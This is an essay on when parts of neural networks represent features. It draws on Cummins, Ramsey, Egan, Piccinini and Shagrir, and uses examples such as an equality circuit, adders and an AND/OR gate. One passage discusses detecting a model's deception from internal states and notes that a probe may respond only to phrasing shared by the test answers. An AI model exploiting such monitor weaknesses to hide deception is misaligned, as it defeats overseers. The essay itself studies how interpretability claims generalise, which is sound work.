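# When a part of a neural network counts as representing the features it processes

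## What does it mean to ask whether part of a network represents a feature?

An artificial neural network is a program that turns inputs into outputs by doing arithmetic on large arrays of numbers. Its designers choose the layout and a training procedure, and the procedure sets the numbers, so nobody writes down the steps that the finished network will follow. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover those steps by examining the network's insides. Its researchers have found parts of networks that add numbers, compare quantities or check whether two items match, and they commonly describe these parts as *representing* something, such as a number, a match or a dog's head. Whether that description is right is partly a philosophical question. Philosophers of cognitive science have argued for decades over what makes a brain state stand for something outside it, and much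 of that argument also applies to networks.

### Weights, activations and circuits

The basic unit of a network is the neuron, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and passes the total through an activation function (Freiesleben, 2023, *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*). A common activation function is ReLU, which leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For example, suppose a ReLU neuron has two inputs, with weights 1 and −1. If the inputs are 1 and 0, the total is 1 and so is the output. If they are 0 and 1, the total is −1 and the output is 0.

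A neuron's output is called its *activation*. Training adjusts the weights little by little to reduce the network's errors, and the weights stay fixed once training ends. The network computes new activations each time it processes an input.

Neurons are arranged in *layers*, and each layer takes the activations of earlier layers as its input. A layer with 1,000 neurons has 1,000 activations, which researchers treat as the coordinates of a point in a 1,000-dimensional space, the layer's *activation space*. A direction in that space combines neurons in fixed proportions, so moving along it raises some activations and lowers others. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field. A direction can therefore be easier to interpret than any of the neurons it combines.

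Most current language models are *transformers*. A transformer has blocks of ordinary neurons, as well as attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another. Each head and block adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, which later parts of the network use as input. Researchers can therefore split the network's internal state into the contributions of its parts, which is one reason transformers suit this kind of study.

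A *component* is any part of a network that a researcher picks out, such as a neuron, an attention head, a layer, or a direction. A *circuit* is a set of connected components that together carry out one operation or task, and it also counts as a component when someone studies it as a unit. Barez and colleagues describe a circuit as part of a graph of the whole computation, in which the nodes are components and the edges are the flow of information between them. The idea owes much to Olah and colleagues (2020), who studied image classifiers in *Zoom In* and proposed that researchers can find meaningful algorithms in a network's weights by tracing the connections between neurons.

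### Two meanings of "feature"

*Zoom In* also treated "feature" as a central term, but used it in two incompatible ways, as the philosopher Iwan Williams documents in *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* (2024). In some sentences a feature is part of the network, as in "Features are connected by weights". In others it is part of the picture, as when Olah and colleagues describe neurons "dedicated to recognizing dog related features, including heads". Williams found that *Toy Models of Superposition*, a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues, also mixes the two senses, but mostly uses "feature" for properties such as the colour red and only occasionally for directions in activation space.

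Researchers still define "feature" in different ways. Barez and colleagues define it as a geometric structure in activation space that predicts the presence of some concept and has a causal bearing on it. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) defines a feature as a pattern in the input that a layer encodes, and uses "feature vector" for the direction that encodes it. Even researchers who agree that features are internal may mean different things. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists several possibilities, including directions, nodes of a circuit, and the units of a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to break activations into many parts, few of them active at once.

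For most engineering purposes the ambiguity is only a nuisance, but it seriously confuses the question of representation, because "this component represents a feature" becomes the odd claim that one internal state represents another. Williams recommends a standard distinction from the philosophy of mind between the *vehicle*, which is the internal state that does the representing, and the *content*, which is what it represents. On a map, the printed lines are vehicles and the content is what they show about the territory. In an image classifier, the vehicle might be one neuron's activation or a region of activation space, and the content might be that a dog's head is present.

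From here on, "feature" means only a property of the input or of the world, such as a number's size or whether a noun is plural. A "vehicle" is an internal state that stands for a feature, and the word "state" alone leaves open whether the state stands for anything.

Because these two notions are distinct, a researcher has to find out both which of a network's states represent something and what those states represent. It is possible to get one right and the other wrong. For example, a researcher may correctly identify the state a classifier relies on to label dogs, but wrongly conclude that it represents dogs when it represents fluffy things in general.

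Machine-learning researchers sometimes use "representation" for any intermediate pattern of activation, as Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) describe the loosest notion, on which any state that carries information about something represents it, so a person's heart rate represents how excited the person is. On that notion, a component that adds two numbers represents them almost automatically. The question has substance only on a narrower notion, on which a representation is a state whose role in the system is to stand for something. Philosophers disagree about what this role requires, but many insist at least that the state carry information about the feature and that the system use this information.

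### The equality circuit

We can make the question concrete with a small circuit that Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) use throughout *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. It has four inputs, A1 to A4, each 0 or 1, and three gates. Each gate takes two values and outputs 1 if they are equal and 0 if they differ. Gate B1 compares A1 with A2, and gate B2 compares A3 with A4. Gate C compares the outputs of B1 and B2, and its output is the circuit's answer.

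In this example, A1 and A2 stand for two shapes, with 1 for a diamond and 0 for a square, and A3 and A4 stand for two faces, with 1 for a smile and 0 for a frown. If the input is diamond, diamond, frown, smile, or 1, 1, 0, 1, then B1 outputs 1 because the shapes match, and B2 outputs 0 because the faces differ. These outputs are unequal, so C outputs 0, meaning the pairs are not alike. If the second diamond is replaced with a square, the input becomes 1, 0, 0, 1. B1 and B2 then both output 0, and C outputs 1 because the pairs are alike in that neither matches.

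The task comes from comparative psychology, where David Premack introduced a version of it in 1983. Researchers have since used it to test whether infants and animals can recognise a relation between relations. Humans and chimpanzees succeed at it, while pigeons and other primates have not. Trained neural networks can generalise on such tasks, though some cognitive scientists thought they would be unable to. Geiger and colleagues report that the inside of one such network matches the three-gate circuit if one looks at suitable directions in its activation space instead of single neurons.

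They also build a network by hand to show what a gate can look like when it consists of neurons. Two neurons do the work of B1. One has the weights 1 and −1 for the first two inputs, like the neuron described earlier, and the other has −1 and 1. Their activations are therefore

max(0, A1 − A2) and max(0, A2 − A1).

Both activations are zero if the two items match, and one is positive if they differ. A second pair of neurons handles A3 and A4 in the same way, and the rest of the network compares the pairs. The activation of one neuron in a pair is not enough to determine whether the items match, since the neuron with weights 1 and −1 also has zero activation when A1 is 0 and A2 is 1. So if this network has a vehicle for "the shapes match", it is the joint state in which two neurons have equal activations.

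### Operands, result and operation

Does gate B2 represent what it processes? As it stands, that question mixes up three things that the gate might be said to represent.

The *operands* are the values that an operation takes as input. For B2 these are the expressions of the two faces. The natural candidates for vehicles are the states A3 and A4, which feed the gate. The gate's own output is a poor candidate because it is 1 for two smiles and also 1 for two frowns, and nothing later in the circuit could recover which it was. Geiger and colleagues assume that the inputs and the final output already have content, because they want to explain how the gates in between get their content. This is a reasonable way to narrow the problem, but anyone asking whether comparing two items is enough for representing them cannot start from the same assumption, because that would assume part of the answer.

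The *result* is what the gate's output would stand for, which here is the fact that the faces match. Geiger and colleagues suggest that if a three-year-old solved the task by this same computation, something in the child's mind would have a content like "those two faces have the same expression". This claim is about the output of B2 and leaves open whether the operands are also represented. Similarly, a component that adds two numbers and produces 8 may have received 3 and 5, or 2 and 6, and a state that stands for 8 does not stand for either pair.

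We can also ask whether part of a network represents the *operation* itself, such as sameness or addition. The equality circuit compares its inputs entirely through its wiring. Its gates only ever compare, so no state of the circuit varies with the operation. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) reviews research on a better candidate, *function vectors* in language models. The hypothesis is that when a prompt contains a few worked examples, such as words each followed by its opposite, a small group of attention heads carries a summary of the transformation that the examples demonstrate. Researchers extract this summary as a single vector and add it to the activations of a chosen layer while the model is running. Such a state varies with the operation and is separate from both the operands and the result, so we can at least ask whether it is a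 vehicle for the operation.

It is easy to mistake the result of a comparison for the operation, because the word "sameness" can name either. When the faces differ, B2's result is that they differ, but its operation is still a check for sameness. This mistake is unlikely with addition, where the result is a number such as 8.

A definition can also introduce the confusion. Freiesleben proposes that part of a model represents a concept if the part is active when instances of the concept occur, and if removing or altering the part changes the concept's role in the model's predictions. For example, a part represents the concept of addition if it is active each time the network adds, and if removing it leaves the network unable to solve addition problems it used to solve. In this example, the definition doesn't settle whether any state stands for 3, 5 or 8. Freiesleben also has in mind the sense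 in which the letter *m* in Newton's law of gravity represents mass, and sets aside the sense in which a mind represents things. William Ramsey's notion of input-output representation instead covers states that one must read as standing for values in order to see a component as doing its job. It therefore applies to operands and results, and doesn't help determine whether anything stands for the operation.

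### Why the answer matters

Interpretability researchers could avoid this question by saying only that a component *responds to* a feature, but they would lose some predictions. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, give an example that shows which ones. They used sparse autoencoders to examine Llama 3.1, an open language model. Another language model had already labelled the autoencoders' units by summarising the texts on which each unit was active. A unit from the middle of the network, labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms", was active on words such as "coffee" and "espresso" and on their German and Japanese counterparts. A unit from a later layer, labelled "references to coffee", was also active on the word "coffin".

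Ronge and colleagues then suppressed the later unit and had Llama continue a sentence about a funeral at which five people lowered something. The model immediately mentioned a coffin without the suppression, but used the word "casket" instead when the unit was suppressed.

Both units respond to coffee, but knowing this doesn't help predict how either will respond to a sentence about a funeral. If the later unit represents coffee, it should be inactive when the subject is burial, and suppressing it should not affect how the network handles that subject. The funeral sentence could therefore test the claim about what the unit represents, and both predictions failed. A content closer to "a word that begins with *coff*" fits the same cases better. The evidence is thin, since it consists of a few examples that the researchers picked by hand, and they acknowledge that in cases like this the fault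 may lie with the automatic label rather than the unit.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) turns this into a standard. A state should generalise as its proposed content would lead one to expect, and that content should be distinguishable from the cue that activates the state. In the coffee case, the cue was a string of letters. More is at stake with deception, which, as Williams and colleagues point out, many researchers hope to detect from a model's internal states. Suppose a state was active in every deceptive answer that a developer tested. If it represents deception, it should also be active when the model deceives someone in a way that no one thought to test. A state that responded only to a turn of phrase shared by the test answers would have been active in all of them too, but it would not be active in the new case.

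## Does a part that adds thereby represent numbers?

Addition maps pairs of numbers to numbers, and numbers are not physical states. Anyone who says that part of a network adds therefore has to explain how a physical thing can do that. The philosopher Robert Cummins (1989) gave an explanation in *Interpretational Semantics*, a chapter of *Meaning and Mental Representation*. His explanation implies that whatever adds also represents numbers. William Ramsey later argued for a similar conclusion about the parts inside a larger system.

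### How a machine can add

Cummins's example is an ordinary adding machine. The user presses the clear key, a number, the plus key, another number and the equals key, and the display changes. Some function *g* describes which display follows which sequence of presses. The machine *satisfies* g, because the inputs and outputs of g are literally states of the machine. It cannot satisfy addition in this sense, because the inputs and outputs of addition are numbers. Instead it *instantiates* addition, which means that g matches addition once we interpret the presses and displays as numbers. If I is the interpretation, the condition is

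g(x) = y if and only if +(I(x)) = I(y).

Here x is a sequence of presses and y is a display. If x is "clear, 3, plus, 4, equals", then I(x) is the pair (3, 4), which addition maps to 7. The condition holds in this case if the machine responds with a display y for which I(y) = 7.

The labels on the keys don't determine what the keys mean in the machine. Suppose the factory swapped the caps of the 2 and 9 keys, so that pressing "2, plus, 1" displays 10. We would call the keys mislabelled. As Cummins points out, that complaint makes sense only if the keys have a meaning in the machine that can differ from the meaning of the symbols printed on them. To find that meaning, we would look for an interpretation under which the machine adds.

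Cummins thinks that once a machine adds, there is no further fact about whether it represents numbers. In the more important sense, Cummins writes, "it represents numbers because it adds", not the other way round. This is the modest sense in which a graph represents a set of data, and Cummins distinguishes it from the meaning of thoughts. This kind of representation also depends on what the rest of the system does. A programmer may intend a data structure to represent an opponent's hand at bridge, but if the program handles the structure wrongly, it doesn't represent the hand. The programmer may be able to fix this without changing the data structure.

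### From the whole machine to its parts

So far this concerns only the inputs and outputs of a whole machine, whereas a component of a network exchanges states with other components. We therefore need a way to explain what a system does through what its parts do. Cummins described one in 1983, which he called *functional analysis*. *Revisiting the mechanism sketch argument* treats it as the received view of explanation in cognitive psychology, and describes it as explaining a complex capacity by an organised set of simpler ones. For example, a recipe divides making hollandaise sauce into steps that the cook can already perform, such as adding three eggs to a bowl.

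*Task decomposition* applies the same method to the tasks a system performs. Palmer and Kimchi (1986) listed it among the assumptions that nearly all information-processing psychologists shared. On their account, a mental event consists of input information, an operation and output information. They held that psychologists can break any complex event into simpler ones at a lower level.

The philosopher John Haugeland described a similar idea in terms of black boxes in "The Nature and Plausibility of Cognitivism" (1978). An *intentional black box* is a device whose inputs and outputs we can interpret so that the outputs make sense given the inputs, for example as sensible replies to an opponent's chess moves. We can do this without knowing how the device works. To explain how it plays chess, we open it and look for smaller boxes, whose inputs and outputs we interpret in the same way.

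Ramsey's chapter *Two notions of representation in the classical computational framework*, from *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), turns this practice into an argument for inner representations. Ramsey was writing about the classical computational theory of cognition, which holds that the mind works by manipulating symbols according to rules. The inner representations are the *input-output representations*, or IO-representations, mentioned earlier. These are states that pass between components, and we must read them as values to see each component as doing its subtask.

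Ramsey's own example is a system that multiplies by repeatedly adding a number to itself. Suppose such a device multiplies 3 by 4. It keeps a running total, which starts at 0, and a counter, which starts at 4. In each round, an inner adder receives the running total and the number 3, and its output becomes the new total, while the counter drops by one. The total goes from 0 to 3, 6, 9 and 12. The counter has then reached zero, so the device stops and outputs 12. Applied to this device, the argument runs as follows:

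1. The whole device multiplies, so its inputs stand for two numbers and its output stands for their product.
2. It multiplies by performing subtasks, and the subtask of one component is to add.
3. What that component does is part of the multiplication only if the states it receives and passes on stand for numbers that occur in the calculation.
4. Therefore, those states stand for numbers.

To illustrate the third premise, suppose the device stores numbers as patterns of high and low voltage, written as 1s and 0s. In the third round, the adder receives 0110 and 0011 and outputs 1001. An engineer could predict everything the adder does from a list of the outputs for every pair of patterns, but the list would not explain why four rounds through the adder produce the product of 3 and 4. If we read the patterns as 6, 3 and 9, we can explain this easily. Multiplying 3 by 4 is the same as adding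 four 3s, and the device has just added the third.

What the inner states stand for depends on how the device works. *Metaphor and Truth*, Tonneau's (2011) review of Ramsey's book, illustrates the argument with 23 × 57 = 1,311. One device might add 57 to a running total twenty-three times, so its successive totals stand for 57, 114, 171 and so on. Another might add 23 × 50 to 23 × 7, so its adder receives states that stand for 1,150 and 161. Both devices give the same answers, so someone would have to examine how a device works inside to check the second premise.

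### The job description challenge

Ramsey thinks a theory of representation must do more than assign contents to states. His *job description challenge* asks theorists to show how a state functions as a representation, and what calling it a representation explains that calling it a cause could not. Hutto (2011), in the review *Representation reconsidered*, says an adequate answer must cover both what determines a state's content and how the state serves as a representation in the larger system.

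Ramsey illustrates the challenge with a biologist who claims to have found a pump in some organism but, when asked how it works as a pump, says only that it absorbs a chemical. The biologist has described a sponge. Likewise, a theorist who calls a brain state a representation but tells us only what causes it and what it causes has described a relay.

The challenge is hard to meet because we can almost always describe a system as containing representations but never strictly have to, as Rick Grush (2008) explains in a review of *Representation Reconsidered*. We could in principle describe every event in a calculator in terms of physics alone. The test is whether talk of representation explains something we couldn't otherwise explain.

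Ramsey thinks IO-representations pass this test. In a passage that Tonneau quotes, Ramsey writes that systems that add or compare chess moves "treat their inputs and outputs as symbols standing for things like numbers". If we stop reading the inner adder's states as numbers, we can still predict its voltages, but we can no longer explain how the device multiplies. Ramsey does not think that a state passes merely by reliably detecting something, or that a system's skill shows that it contains a representation.

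### Does the whole system need content first?

The hollandaise recipe also divides a task into subtasks, and the cook passes the result of one step to the next, but beaten egg yolks don't stand for anything. Dividing a task into subtasks therefore isn't enough for representation, and the difference between making the sauce and multiplying must lie in the first premise. Multiplying, unlike making a sauce, is defined by what its inputs and outputs stand for.

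Ramsey accepts this starting point. According to Tonneau, the argument begins with the fact that some of a cognitive system's inputs and outputs are conventional representations, such as the spoken or written "23" and "57" that a person receives and the "1311" they give as an answer. Sprevak's *Review of Representation Reconsidered* (2011) adds the example of an agent that turns the language it hears into language it speaks. Computations are made up of smaller computations, which also need representations as inputs and outputs, so a theorist who describes the whole process as a computation has to accept inner representations too. The argument works only if the system's inputs and outputs already have content, because it extends content from them to the inner states.

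The first premise also protects the argument from a charge of circularity. Grush reports that Ramsey rejects a popular case for treating computational symbols as beliefs because it assumes that the symbols should implement everyday psychology or explain rationality. One might similarly object that we can see the adder as adding only if we already read its states as numbers, since adding is an operation on states that stand for numbers. The argument would then seem to assume its conclusion. The reply is that we had a separate reason to think the device multiplies. We explain its multiplying by supposing that a part of it adds, and the contents of the inner states are part of that explanation. This reply would not be available if we found an isolated component and knew nothing about the system it came from.

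Relying on outer content creates a problem. By Sprevak's account, Ramsey requires a mental representation to be capable of having content of its own, not just content that comes from someone's use of it. The numerals on a calculator get their meaning from how people use them. If the calculator's inner states get their content from those numerals, then that content presumably also depends on people's use. The same worry applies to a language model that answers a multiplication question, because the people who wrote its training text had already given the digits a meaning.

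Cummins avoids this problem. Suppose archaeologists dig up a strange device with a handle and have no idea how to enter a number or read an answer. If they find an interpretation under which its changes of state are additions, they have discovered what those states represent without needing an earlier convention. But then representation requires only an interpretation, and the archaeologists might find more than one. Ramsey's version requires more at the start, though it ties the inner contents to a task we already know the system performs.

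### Are the states representations, or do we only need to describe them that way?

The second and third premises assume that tasks have parts. Calvo Garzón and García Rodríguez (2009), in *Where is Cognitive Science Heading?*, doubt that many do. Adding may be a natural part of multiplying, but it is hard to say what the natural parts of recognising a face would be, and people may recognise faces in different ways on different occasions. This is a good reason not to assume that every skill divides neatly into parts, but it does not count against the argument in cases where somebody has found such a division.

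Their other objection, if it worked, would apply even to multiplication. They argue that addition and multiplication are the operations they are because of what people do, so the relation between the two also depends on people. Ramsey wanted to explain representation without presupposing a thinking agent, and they conclude that his argument presupposes one after all. I think this conflates two facts. Human practice may well determine which operation "addition" names, but whether a given device reaches 12 by way of 3, 6 and 9 or looks up the answer in a stored table depends on the device.

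A more serious difficulty comes from classical computation. Samuels (2018), in *Classical computational models*, explains that classical algorithms work on the form of symbols, just as the school method of multiplication works on written numerals and not on the numbers they represent. A pupil who adds 27 and 15 writes a 2 under the 7 and the 5 and carries 1, following rules that can be stated in terms of shapes and columns alone. In the same way, the inner adder would produce 1001 from 0110 and 0011 whether or not those patterns stood for anything. A critic can therefore agree that *we* have to read the states as numbers to understand the device, but deny that they stand for numbers apart from our reading. Ramsey took this objection seriously. Tonneau notes that later in his book Ramsey doubts whether IO-representations really play a representational role or only seem to.

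We can make the argument less dependent on how anyone sees the device. Whether a device multiplies by adding is a fact about it, and we saw with 23 × 57 that a claim that it does can be false. If a device does multiply by adding, and could not do so unless its inner states stood for numbers, then those states stand for numbers whether or not anyone interprets them that way.

The critic must then say that something weaker would make the claim true, such as a reliable match between voltages and numbers. Cummins comes close to this view, holding that the match provides the explanation and that "representation" is a convenient name for it. Tonneau thinks a match is not enough for representation. A key opens a lock because its shape matches the lock's, and the person at the door relies on that match, but the key does not represent the lock. Tonneau uses this example against the other notion of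 representation that Ramsey accepts, the *S-representation*, which is part of an internal model that a system uses in place of the thing modelled. The example is also relevant to the adder, because Ramsey allows that IO-representations in numerical computation may be a special type of S-representation.

One difference between the key and the adder helps Ramsey. A key succeeds when it turns the lock, and we can say so without supposing that the key stands for anything. The multiplier succeeds when it gives the right answer, and an output can only be a right answer if it stands for a number. So the inner states contribute to a kind of success that we cannot describe without mentioning content. I don't think this forces the critic to give in, because it might be enough for the final output to have content, while the inner states merely correspond to numbers. But it does narrow the disagreement.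 Both sides can accept that the inner states correspond to numbers and that the device reaches correct answers through this correspondence. They disagree about whether standing for a number requires anything more.

### What fixes the content?

Even if we accept the conclusion, we don't yet know what makes the state 0110 stand for 6. Sprevak separates these two issues when he criticizes Ramsey's account of S-representation. Ramsey argues that classical theories are committed to internal models, because otherwise we could not explain how reasoning with a model leads an agent to correct conclusions about the world. He then infers that a model represents something because their structures match. Sprevak agrees that classical theories are committed to internal models, but he rejects this inference. A crude map can represent the United Kingdom without matching its structure, and the letters of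 a car's registration can have the same structure as the letters of a dog's name without representing them. A model might instead get its content from its causes or its history.

The same separation applies to the inner adder, although Sprevak does not apply it there. Task decomposition gives someone who explains the device this way a reason to accept that its inner states have content, and it indicates that the explanation needs those contents to be 3, 6, 9 and 12. It does not specify the relation between a state and a number that gives the state its content. Ramsey recognises the general distinction in a comment on Gualtiero Piccinini's blog post *Ramsey Reconsiders Representation*, where he says that philosophers have paid too much attention to how content is determined and too little to how something functions as a representation. In the post, Piccinini holds that the IO notion is too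 weak to rely on by itself, and he would support it with the idea that a system has recruited a state because of the information the state carries.

The argument also supports attributing only limited content to the adder. In *How to think about mental content*, Frances Egan distinguishes the *mathematical content* of a computational state from its *cognitive content*, and gives them different roles in explanation. If the device is working out the price of four tickets at £3 each, its running total stands for 6 halfway through. It would also stand for 6 at that point if the device were counting the legs of four three-legged stools. The adder's subtask gives us a reason to attribute the number, but we would need to look at the wider task to learn whether the number is a price.

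### Can a learned network qualify?

Ramsey reserved IO-representations for classical systems. According to Calvo Garzón and García Rodríguez, he held that explanations of neural networks involve neither task decomposition nor simulation, so any representations people find in networks must be of another, less respectable kind. They suspect that he was thinking of small three-layer networks, such as one trained to tell mines from rocks. Such a network has only one layer between its input and its output, which leaves little room for one subtask to feed another.

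Grush objects that Ramsey conflates two classifications. One sorts systems by architecture, for example into classical programs and neural networks, and the other sorts representations by kind. The two need not correspond, since classical systems can have tacit representations, which Ramsey associates with networks, and some non-classical models of the brain use internal simulations, which Ramsey associates with classical systems. Grush's review sets IO-representations aside, but Piccinini extends the conclusion to them and holds that neural networks can rely on the kind of decomposition they involve.

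The premises support Piccinini's view. They do not require explicit rules, a programmer, or a separate symbol for each value, and the bridge program showed that a programmer's intentions would not settle the matter. In the equality circuit, gate C can compare the two pairs only if the states it receives stand for whether the shapes match and whether the faces match. This is also true when a network encodes each match in the joint activity of two neurons. So the argument applies to a learned network if the network divides its task in this way.

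The code of a classical program is good evidence of how its task divides into parts, but researchers have to discover the division in a learned network, and they may find that there isn't one. A network trained on the multiplication table up to 12 × 12 could store all 144 answers. It would give the right output for 3 × 4 without adding anything, so the argument would give us no reason to posit inner representations of 6 or 9, although it would not rule them out. Researchers who find an adder must also decide what counts as a proper match between the network's states and the steps of an algorithm. Geiger and colleagues regard that decision as closely connected to the role of representation in computational explanation.

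A component whose outputs are sums does not necessarily represent numbers. Suppose an alarm has two sensors, each of which outputs 1 if it detects movement and 0 if it doesn't. A component adds the two outputs, and the alarm sounds if the total is at least 1. On Cummins's account, the component represents numbers because it instantiates addition. Ramsey's argument gives us no reason to agree, since we can explain everything the component contributes by saying that its output shows whether at least one sensor has detected movement. The difference between a total of 1 and a total of 2 has no effect on the alarm. But if an engineer connects the same component to a system that sends one guard for each sensor that has detected movement, we have to read its output as 2 to explain why two guards arrive, even though the component itself hasn't changed.

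## Which features does it represent if the same part can be read as doing several operations?

The argument from task decomposition uses the operation a component performs to determine what its states represent. It assumes we can tell which operation that is. But several operations can describe the same component equally well, and its states represent different things under each.

### One gate, two logical functions

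Some electronic gates have two inputs and one output, each at either a low or a high voltage, and the output is high only when both inputs are high. If high means 1 and low means 0, such a gate computes AND, which gives 1 only if both inputs are 1. If high means 0 and low means 1, the same gate computes OR, which gives 1 if at least one input is 1.

| Inputs | Output | If high means 1 (AND) | If high means 0 (OR) |
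|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| low, high | low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| high, low | low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

In *The indeterminacy of computation*, Fresco, Copeland and Wolf (2021) trace this kind of example to Ralph Slutz, an electronic engineer who described one in about 1950. They argue that neither reading is privileged, so there is no fact about which function the gate computes. More evidence about the gate would not settle which one it computes, because the table already gives its output for every combination of inputs.

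Most logical functions have this problem. The only exceptions are functions that stay the same when 0 and 1 are swapped in both the inputs and the output, as NOT does. According to a formula from Fresco and colleagues, these make up 4 of the 16 functions with two inputs, but only one in 65,536 of those with five. The gates in the equality circuit have the problem, because the swap turns a check for whether two values are equal into a check for whether they differ.

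### Adding or multiplying

Numbers raise the same difficulty. Suppose a device has states numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and goes into state 5 when it receives states 2 and 3. If state *n* stands for the number *n*, the device has added 2 and 3. But if state *n* stands for 2ⁿ, its inputs stand for 4 and 8 and its output stands for 32, so it has multiplied them. This works for every pair of inputs because

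2ᵐ × 2ⁿ = 2ᵐ⁺ⁿ.

People have used this in slide rules, which multiply by adding lengths proportional to the logarithms of the numbers marked on them.

Cummins considers a similar problem in *Interpretational Semantics*. If any one-to-one matching counted as an interpretation, every adding machine would also be a multiplying machine. Cummins finds this unacceptable, since it took real work to design calculators that do both. He therefore requires an interpretation to be *direct*, which means roughly that the machine, not the interpretation, must do the computing. Suppose someone reads the keys of an ordinary adder in the normal way but tries to read its display as a product. They must read "4" as 4 after entering 2 and 2, but as 3 after entering 1 and 3. They can only do this by ignoring the display and working out the product themselves.

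Reading state n as 2ⁿ passes this test, because state 4 stands for 16 whether it results from states 2 and 2 (4 × 4) or from states 1 and 3 (2 × 8). We have to calculate 2ⁿ to read the device this way, but Cummins does not want to disqualify a base-3 adding machine just because its numerals are hard to translate. Cummins admits to having no definition of directness and no general account of what is wrong with reading "5" as Richard Nixon.

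Even without such contrived readings, several would usually remain, and Cummins accepts them all, because the explanation of how a machine adds is no worse if the machine also does something else. But this means that what a state represents depends on which operation we treat the device as performing. State 3 represents 3 when we treat the device as adding, and 8 when we treat it as multiplying.

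### Does content settle which function a part computes?

In *The Nature of Physical Computation*, Oron Shagrir (2022) defends a *semantic view*, on which a physical system computes partly because its states represent things. He thinks we need to choose between the readings, and that the content of those states allows us to.

Shagrir argues for this in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, using the example of a gate that controls a mechanical arm. The example has two set-ups, described here using the gate in the table. In the first, sensors on the left and right of the arm's gripping surface send a high voltage when something touches them, and the arm moves when the gate's output is high. The arm moves only if there is contact on both sides, and we explain this by saying that the gate computes AND. In the second, contact produces a low voltage and the arm moves when the output is low. Contact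 on either side is now enough to move the arm, and we explain this by saying that the gate computes OR.

The gate is physically the same in both set-ups. Shagrir explains the difference by saying that a high voltage represents contact in the first set-up and the absence of contact in the second. Mark Sprevak also appeals to representational content to determine what a system computes.

This view is awkward for the argument from task decomposition. We hoped to learn what a component's states stand for by finding out which operation it performs. But if the operation depends on what the states stand for, we need to know something about what they stand for before we can identify the operation.

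Frances Egan replies in *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir* that the relevant facts are causal. The arm moves differently because different voltages reach the gate, and we can describe this without mentioning representation. That seems right as an explanation of the movements. But Egan also claims that the gate's computation is fully determinate once we specify how the gate behaves under different voltages. This is less convincing, because the table specifies exactly that behavior and fits both AND and OR. The two set-ups differ in the connections outside the gate.

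### Computation without representation

Piccinini also looks outside the component to identify its operation, but he doesn't appeal to content. On the *mechanistic account* in his *Physical Computation* (2015), a computing system is a mechanism whose function is to transform its states according to a rule, and those states need not represent anything. To decide between AND and OR, we find out whether contact raises or lowers the voltage and which voltage moves the arm.

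Neuroscientists have investigated a neuron that helps locusts escape from approaching objects in this way. Fresco and colleagues describe how Fabrizio Gabbiani's group asked whether the neuron adds or multiplies two signals, one related to how large the object appears and the other to how fast its image is growing. Adding the signals could not account for the neuron's firing rates, and the group found evidence that the neuron multiplies them by adding logarithms. The branches that receive the speed signal compress it logarithmically, the signals sum where the branches meet, and the part that generates the neuron's output roughly exponentiates the sum. A slide rule also multiplies by adding logarithms, but the parallel is not exact because the neuron transforms the size signal differently.

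We can still describe the place where the signals meet, on its own, as either adding or multiplying. Fresco and colleagues think the surrounding parts of the neuron select multiplication but don't make it the only function computed there. In another visual task, different surroundings might select addition.

One difficulty for Piccinini's approach is that the surroundings may also be open to several readings. If they compute too, we can reinterpret them together with the component. Fresco and colleagues accept that researchers may sometimes be able to establish only that the component computes one function *if* its surroundings compute another. Some philosophers therefore appeal to the environment outside the system. Joe Dewhurst instead identifies computations by physical properties such as specific voltages. That removes the ambiguity, but, as Fresco and colleagues object, it implies that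 an electrical AND gate and a hydraulic one compute different functions.

Piccinini's account also weakens the connection between operation and content. If a system can compute without representing, we can't conclude that a component's states stand for numbers just because it computes a sum. We would need a further reason, such as Ramsey's starting point that the task of the whole system is defined by what its inputs and outputs stand for.

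### Egan's two kinds of content

Egan's *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025) gives content a more modest role. Egan accepts that representational vehicles are real, but denies that any special relation connects them to what they represent. Egan's *Brains Blog* precis of the book (2026) also describes content as inessential, meaning a state of the same kind could have had different content or none.

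The numbers we attribute to an adder's states are their mathematical content. Egan thinks there is little point in asking whether the states *really* represent these numbers, because attributing them just follows from describing the device as computing addition. That description is justified if it correctly captures the device's causal organisation.

Cognitive content, which concerns things like flies and edges, belongs to what Egan calls a *gloss*, an informal description that connects the theory to the ability we wanted to explain. The standard example is a state in a frog's brain that makes the frog strike with its tongue and correlates with flies, frog food and small dark moving things. Egan writes in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation* that "explanatory focus resolves indeterminacy": a theorist studying the frog's place in its environment may prefer "fly", while one studying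 its visual mechanisms may prefer "small dark moving thing".

On this view, a component that adds represents numbers only in a very weak sense. In *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, Orlandi (2026) doubts that mathematical content should be called content. Egan compares it to measurement, but an object with a mass of seven grams does not represent the number seven. Orlandi also argues that our inability to say exactly what an animal's neurons represent does not make the answer depend on our interests. An aneroid barometer can serve as an altimeter or a tyre gauge, depending on what it measures and in what context.

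The AND/OR gate is a further problem because it has two equally good *mathematical* contents. If the choice between them depends on the theorist's interests, mathematical content starts to look like part of the gloss, but Egan wants it to be part of the theory. If the choice depends on the gate's surroundings, Egan's position becomes closer to Piccinini's.

### What fixes the reading in a network?

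Evidence about how to read a component can come from how the network encodes its inputs, how it uses the component's output, and what task it learned.

Suppose a network receives the numerals "4" and "8", and the encoding puts a component's two input states at positions 2 and 3 along a direction in activation space. The component's output is at position 5. Looking only at the component, we might say it adds 2 and 3. From the encoding, we also know that these input states occur when the numbers in the text are 4 and 8.

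We also need to know what later layers do with the output. If they turn position 5 into the answer "32", the component is helping the network multiply. If they produce "5" instead, the component works in the same way, but the network's answer is the number of times one must double 1 to get the product of 4 and 8.

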